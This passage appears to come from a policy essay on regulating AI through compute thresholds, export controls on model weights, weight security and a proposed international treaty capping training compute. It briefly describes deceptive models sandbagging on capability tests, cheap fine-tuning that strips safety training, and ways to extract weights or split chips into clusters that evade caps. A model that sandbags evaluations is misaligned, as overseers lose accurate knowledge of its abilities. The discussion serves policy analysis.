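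The control on weights never operated in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In May 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule would legally remain in effect until the department formally repealed it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). In December, the investor newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the department had done so.

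The repeal was probably part of the chip rule of 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for chips, and both accounts mention special treatment for American companies in five countries. The official announcement, BIS (2026), covers customers who use restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries and does not mention weights.

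The Commerce Department had meanwhile tried a different approach to closed models, ordering Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

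The Harvard Law Review essay gives reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. It argues that letting someone query a model is probably not an export, because the user sees only the answers, but that giving someone access to the weights probably is. Whatever the courts would have decided, Anthropic was able to cut off every user because it had kept the weights. Meta could not have done the same with LLaMA after its weights leaked.

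### Guarding the weights

Outsiders can only partly judge how well companies protect their weights, because publishing the details would help thieves. In 2024 researchers at RAND sorted the possible defences into five levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states, and said that reaching it would require much more investment over the following years. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. It said its protections were meant to stop criminals and most other thieves, but not a state that singled the company out or a sophisticated insider.

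The Diffusion Rule would have set a common standard for some data centres. The standard required them to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff, keep logs and pay for a yearly outside assessment. They also had to monitor every route by which the weights could leave and cap the amount of data sent over each one. Any route fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, well-defined interface that the operator had checked for extraction attacks.

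For the 1 TB model, the six-month limit works out to

10^12 bytes / (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A token of text takes about four bytes, so the limit is about 16,000 tokens per second. The service for 10 million users would send out more than a million tokens per second, about seventy times the limit. Slowing every route down would therefore not be enough, and the operator would also have to check that the outgoing data was answers and not pieces of the file. A larger model is easier to protect by limiting the rate, because its file takes longer to extract at any given rate.

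Security of this kind is the closest equivalent for weights to the locks and seals used on nuclear material. But if it fails, recovering the stolen file can't make up for the failure the way recovering stolen plutonium can, because police can't know how many copies the thief has already sent elsewhere.

### Living agents

Some dangerous materials reproduce, and the law treats them differently from those that don't. The American regulations on "select agents" cover the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Laboratories that hold them must register and admit inspectors, and their staff must pass a federal background check. The regulations exempt small amounts of toxins, such as up to 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 mg of ricin, but set no exempt amount for the living bacteria and viruses on the list.

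A milligram of toxin remains a milligram, but a bacterium that divides every half hour could, with enough food, become about a trillion bacteria after 40 doublings, or 20 hours. Together they would weigh about a gram. A limit on the initial amount would therefore restrict the holder for less than a day.

If lawmakers treated weights like living agents, the number of copies someone held would not matter. Anyone who held a listed model would have duties, including reporting theft or loss, even if someone else had trained it. Training compute would only help officials decide which models to list. The Diffusion Rule went partway towards this, since it controlled transfers of weights and set conditions on where some holders could store them.

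Smallpox shows that governments can confine something that reproduces. After doctors eradicated the disease, countries destroyed their samples or gave them up, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus. The arrangement depended on having few holders and almost no legitimate demand. Even so, in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on a government campus in Maryland.

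The comparison between pathogens and weights fails in several places. Officials can list a pathogen by name because they know what disease it causes, and a laboratory can identify it with a test. A new model has no record of its effects, and its developer may not know everything it can do. Pathogens also have few legitimate users, whereas a capable language model may have millions. A registration system that suits a few hundred laboratories would be very intrusive if it applied to everyone who had downloaded a popular model.

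Officials exempt some pathogen strains that are too weak to cause serious disease, and the exemption ends if somebody restores their virulence. Developers similarly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training the trillion-parameter model on them once would take 6 × 10^16 operations, which is less than a billionth of 10^26, so no rule based on the compute used for a modification could catch it.

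Weights also resemble a pathogen's genetic sequence, which people can copy for free. Scientists have published the sequences of smallpox and the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and nobody can withdraw them. The regulations cover physical genetic material that can produce certain viruses, not the sequence in a database. Governments can still intervene at several points after a sequence is published, because making the virus takes skill, equipment and synthetic DNA. They have less left to control once weights are published, since running the model takes some chips and free software.

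### The case for open weights

There is a respectable argument that the world is better off if everyone can have a model's weights. Nobody argues this for plutonium, which is another reason to be careful with the nuclear comparison. People who download a model can study it without the developer's permission, adapt it to their own language and use it on confidential data without sending that data to a foreign company. A small number of companies and governments also have less power over others if they cannot switch the technology off. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June 2026 because it was switched off.

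Access to published weights matters most in countries without much hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, and China about 15 percent. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but many can run a published one. Published weights give these countries a share in the benefits of AI, roughly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons a share in the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology.

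The paper also argues that restricting open models would push people towards providers and informal channels that are harder to supervise. Its evidence is mixed. Chip smuggling shows that buyers evade hardware controls. A survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but those tools were mostly public services, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if weights became harder to get.

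It also argues that closed models have the same weakness. The experiment with ten examples worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent this attack, but it lets the company block harmful examples, close the account and repair the service once it learns of the problem. The company can't do any of this when the weights are on someone else's computer.

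The strongest practical argument for openness is that one country's restrictions may achieve little. Many of the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. An American ban on publishing weights would not apply to them, and it would leave users elsewhere with Chinese models instead of American ones. The importance of any one release depends on how much it adds to what people can already download. A model that is no better than existing open ones adds very little, but the first model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon could add a great deal.

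Timing matters because a developer that holds its weights back for six months can still publish them afterwards, but cannot take them back once they are published. Waiting also delays the benefits to researchers and poorer countries. This drawback is modest if the delay is short and the developer uses it to test the model, and greater if the delay becomes a permanent refusal to publish.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes leaving weights open and putting the controls in the hardware instead. Chips would have to prove what they were running, and those that could not would be limited in how much they could compute. This could limit large-scale use without restricting who may download a model. It would have less effect on the single copy running on 13 chips, especially if those chips predate the controls.

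## Choosing a threshold and keeping it current

The IAEA still uses uranium figures from 1980. A compute threshold goes out of date much sooner, so legislators who write one also have to decide who will change it, how often and in which direction. They can use a fixed number as a first filter, let officials revise the threshold, tie it to the largest current models, exempt small companies, or test capabilities directly. Each design addresses only some of the differences between compute and plutonium.

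### A fixed number as a first filter

A fixed threshold works best when crossing it has limited consequences. Heim and Koessler recommend that crossing it trigger notification, testing and perhaps some early precautions, which the developer can drop if the tests show they are unnecessary. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold then loses some time and money but can still release the model.

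EU law lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it crossed 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission has designated the model as posing systemic risk, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler described three possible thresholds. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold there would have covered only future models. A threshold of 10^25 covered the leading models of the time, and 10^24 would have added a wide safety margin but brought many harmless models under regulation. They also suggested a margin of about tenfold to allow for better ways of improving a model after pre-training.

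These descriptions soon went out of date. In February 2025, less than sixteen months after President Biden's order, xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make it the first known model above the order's threshold.

When a compute threshold is used as a first filter, it matters little that computing is used up, because a developer can report a run before it starts. The filter doesn't help with better algorithms or copied weights, and a model below the threshold isn't given the tests that might have shown it to be dangerous.

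### Revision by officials

Most laws with a compute threshold let somebody change it. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through delegated acts, which need no new law, though the Parliament or the member states can block them. Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

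Heim and Koessler propose that officials re-examine a threshold at least every couple of months. The EU has been much slower. Its consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

Officials also need to know which way to move the number. Suppose the largest training run today takes 10^26 FLOP, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and methods become three times as efficient each year. A regulator who starts with a threshold of 10^25 could try to keep it at a tenth of the largest run, or keep it at the capability that 10^25 buys today:

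| Years from now | A tenth of the largest run | The same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years the two figures are about 1,700-fold apart. Raising the threshold keeps the duties on the leading developers, but other developers then face no special duties when they train models more capable than the ones that first worried the regulator. Lowering it keeps those capabilities under the rules but brings in many more developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, and most of their developers were far from the frontier.

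Article 51(3) does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. The phrase "state of the art" suggests raising it, as does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But the article also mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler find its reference to "increased hardware efficiency" ambiguous, because an operation does the same work whatever it costs. Cheaper hardware does let more developers reach 10^25 operations. A regulator might raise the threshold to exempt them, but would be accepting more risk.

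Heim and Koessler add that a threshold might have to fall at most as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves. If banks and hospitals improve their cyber defences, for example, a model that could have broken into their networks this year may be much less dangerous in three years. Officials may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

Lowering a threshold eventually becomes impractical because inspectors could not watch every computer capable of reaching it. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Their threshold was 10^21 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues, and member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second takes 29 days to reach 10^21. If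 the members lowered the threshold threefole every year to keep up with better methods, it would be about 4 × 10^18 after five years, and the same chip would reach it in less than three hours.

A legislature could set a separate threshold for each purpose, one that rises over time for reports from leading developers and one that falls over time for a particular dangerous capability. To set the falling threshold, officials would need to know how much compute the capability takes, which they may not learn until someone has trained a model that has it.

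### How many models a fixed threshold would cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because budgets grow and chips get cheaper. The forecast mentioned earlier is that 165 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's latest count is 33, plus 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher.

GPT-4, probably the first of these models, came out in March 2023, so developers released about 15 a year up to mid-2025. At that rate the total would reach about 85 by the end of 2028. Reaching 165 would take an average of 38 a year. Such a sharp acceleration is plausible, because once the largest runs are far above a threshold, many second-tier models cross it too, but the count is too old to show whether it has begun.

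The count is also uncertain. If a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The European Commission may provide better numbers, since it must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

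The higher American threshold only delays the problem. Two models on Epoch AI's list are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. At a steady growth rate between those dates, the median would be close to 120 by the start of 2029. The other forecast gives 81. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so they do not independently confirm each other.

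Both forecasts could also be too low for a regulator's purposes. Epoch AI's projection covers only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or heavily used, and it treats later versions of a model as part of the original. Of the 324 models Epoch AI thought were above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 counted as notable.

### A threshold relative to the largest models

A law could instead cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. Heim and Koessler mention this as a way to make a threshold adjust automatically. The workload would stay manageable, since historically about three notable models a year have exceeded that level, and Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 in 2030.

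If a threshold were set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, one developer could move it a long way. At the end of 2024, the highest numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Two months later, Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. The rules would then have stopped covering Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 each, although neither had become any safer.

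The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. If one company trained a huge model that was no better than smaller ones, the developers of those smaller models could escape duties meant for the most capable models.

This design deals with growing budgets and faster hardware, which cause a fixed threshold to cover more and more models. But it makes the problem of better algorithms worse, because the rules stop covering a capability once it is no longer new, which is also when more people can reproduce it.

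### Company size and revenue

SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A revenue test keeps small firms exempt from these duties as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million today. If hardware performance per dollar rises 35% a year, the same run will cost about $3 million in five years. A compute threshold alone would then cover start-ups and university groups that legislators had meant to leave out.

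Revenue is a good measure of whether an organisation can afford a compliance department, but a poor measure of whether it can do harm. A well-funded start-up may train a very capable model before it earns anything, and a government laboratory has no revenue. Nuclear law has no equivalent exemption, because 8 kg of plutonium is equally dangerous whatever the revenue of the organisation holding it.

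The number of users measures how many people depend on a model. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and the Commission can take this into account when deciding whether to designate the model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to find the most widely used models. The number of users is known only after a model's release, so this test cannot prompt early precautions. It would also miss a model with only a few users, even if they use it to design a weapon.

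### Capability tests

Testers examine the finished model, so they don't need to know how its developer trained it. A model trained with better algorithms or a larger "teacher" model has to pass the same tests as one that took an enormous training run. Testing therefore doesn't depend on what 10^25 FLOP can produce, which changes over time, or on settling which computing to count.

Test results are much less reliable than a count of operations. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A developer can pick favourable tests or train a model to do badly on the ones that matter. A deceptive model might also underperform without being trained to, which researchers call "sandbagging". To check the results, a regulator would need access to the model and expert staff. Publishing the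 results could help competitors by revealing the developer's progress.

Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also describe Righetti's argument that a model unable to answer biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would prefer tests that could convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe.

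A trial like Righetti's would be slow and expensive, so a regulator would still need a cheap way to choose which models to test, such as a compute threshold.

### American limits on exported supercomputers

Officials have already tried to keep a computing threshold current. During the 1990s and early 2000s, American companies needed a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls*, an early report on the policy, explains that a higher figure meant a faster machine in theory but did not measure its actual performance on a given task.

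| Date | Licence needed above | Development behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS, up from 1,500 | A Stanford study doubted that controls could keep up with technology |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Computing power was advancing rapidly |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Officials expected powerful new servers to be widely available |
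| By June 2006 | A new unit, Weighted TeraFlops | Officials and companies had called MTOPS outdated |

The table omits some smaller steps and a separate level for civilian buyers, which the government dropped in 2000. Altogether, presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised them almost a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That is about 2.4-fold a year over eight years.

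The limit rose unevenly. The Register (2001) reported that it went from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in President Clinton's last year in office. This 42-fold increase exceeded that year's improvement in computer speed because the government was catching up after leaving the 1996 figure in place for several years. Many officials had also stopped believing that the controls worked, because buyers could get computers from other countries.

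That belief was not well supported at first. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* found that China, India and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries.

But the market was changing. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* (November 1999) listed the speeds of single-processor and multiprocessor computers that would be available by 2000 and, separately, the speeds that military applications needed. An export limit is practical only while military applications need faster computers than companies sell in bulk.

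Clusters made the limit still harder to defend, since a buyer could link many permitted machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepted that clusters would spread computing power but found that the government had not properly justified raising the limit to 85,000, because it had not considered every military use of the faster computers or their effect on national security. The Defense Department concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer, but a few months later, in 2002, the State Department held that clusters made effective control impossible.

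The last increase in the MTOPS limit had the least convincing justification. The government expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, capable of about 190,000 MTOPS, to be widely available in early 2002. It named ten companies that would sell them, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one by May. The forecast had come from industry, which told officials that foreign competitors would capture the market if the limit was not raised. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply itself.

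By June 2006 the government had switched to Weighted TeraFlops, a unit based on floating-point operations per second that weights processors by type. The new unit replaced an outdated measure but did not improve how officials chose the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again failed to fully address what Congress required.

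This history is good evidence about limits on machine speed. An AI chip rated at 10^15 operations per second is roughly 5,000 times as fast as the January 2002 limit, although the two figures count different kinds of operation. A rule covering computing clusters above a certain speed will need the same constant revision, and companies that want to sell more chips will supply much of the evidence for those revisions.

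Anyone setting an AI threshold has to allow for both faster hardware and better algorithms. Faster hardware is less of a problem for thresholds based on training compute, because it does not change what 10^25 operations can produce. Better algorithms do change it, and the MTOPS record cannot show how quickly. Programs with military uses may have needed fewer operations by 2002 than in 1993, but the official reports compared computer speeds and did not measure progress in software.

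The United States raised its limit in 2002 without first getting agreement from the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinated such controls. State Department officials said this could make future agreements harder to reach. A treaty threshold that needed frequent changes would create the same problem for its members.

### A treaty that caps compute and restricts research

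A regulator who keeps changing a threshold accepts that algorithms will improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose slowing that improvement instead. They work at MIRI, which also produced the estimate of sixtyfold progress a year. They want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until researchers can make it safe, which they think could take decades.

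The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Governments would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

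| Provision | Difference from nuclear material that it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody can recall a model once copies spread, so the ban stops developers from making it | Models that already exist |
| Monitoring of runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A finished model does not show how many operations it took | Runs on small, unmonitored clusters |
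| Limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites | Operations leave nothing to weigh, but inspectors can count chips | Hidden chips and clusters that work together |
| Restrictions on research | Better algorithms make each operation more productive | Work that needs little equipment |

The limits on chips and training fit together fairly well for large runs. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limits fit less well for small runs, because the same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. Its owner would legally need approval for any run above that size, but no inspector would be there to detect an unapproved one.

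Better algorithms would make this gap more serious. Sixteen chips can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. If methods kept improving threefold a year, in three years a run of that size could do what takes about 5.4 × 10^24 operations today, which is more than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. They propose restricting research on algorithms so that the threshold would not have to keep falling. The Executive Council could still change the threshold, and they want few parties involved in changes so that the council could act quickly.

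The cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and towards the upper end of the range that Scholefield and colleagues found in other treaty proposals, from 10^21 to 10^25. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they prefer a low figure because setting it too high could have such bad consequences. They accept that some models anyone can already download were trained with more compute than the cap allows, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Developers could keep running existing models but could not train another at that scale.

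Copied weights would therefore remain a problem only for models that already exist. A 16-chip cluster could run a copy of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, which needs 13 chips. The treaty would leave such copies alone and rely on stopping anyone from training a more dangerous model.

### Objections to the draft

The research restrictions are the hardest part to enforce because a test of a new training method can be very small. The largest transformer in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 operations, or four minutes on one chip. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. These could expose a large secret project, but probably not two people testing a new method. The cap on training would help somewhat, because some methods show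 their full benefit only in runs too large to be legal.

A low cap also makes each missing chip matter more. The estimated 5,300 chips in the American smuggling case would need about 54 days to reach the EU's threshold, but less than six days to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could also form 331 clusters of 16 chips, each of which would look legal by itself. If 100 such clusters could train together over the internet, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days. American officials faced the same problem when buyers linked permitted computers to get around the MTOPS limits.

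Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through sales records, power use, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. They also estimate that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. They would put pressure on other states through sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. Disrupting a state's projects could start a conflict if that state regarded its data centres as vital.

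The draft would also limit what people may study and publish. A precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Even when this kind of secrecy failed, a reader still needed nuclear material to build a bomb, whereas someone who learned a better training method could use it on 16 permitted chips.

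AI research also has many more peaceful uses than bomb design does. A method that trains a model with less compute makes translation cheaper and superintelligence easier to build, so officials would have to judge research by where it might lead. Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted but expect that the restrictions may eventually expand. They concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the present course riskier because governments or companies could use advanced AI to gain extreme power.

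The burden would begin well below the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, so university groups and small companies would often need approval. BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would have needed it. Scher and colleagues themselves list larger drawbacks: the world would give up useful new AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

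They think the alternative is worse. They cite many experts who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and say that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A reader who believes that figure will accept almost any of these drawbacks if the agreement would work, but a reader who thinks the danger is remote, or that the treaty would mainly stop honest developers, will not. The dispute is mostly about how likely the danger is and whether the treaty would work, and nuclear experience is more relevant to the second question.

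Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and outline stages leading up to it. In the meantime, researchers can keep improving their methods. If efficiency triples every year for five years before the agreement takes effect, a cap that allowed only what 10^24 FLOP could produce in 2025 would have to be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring training.
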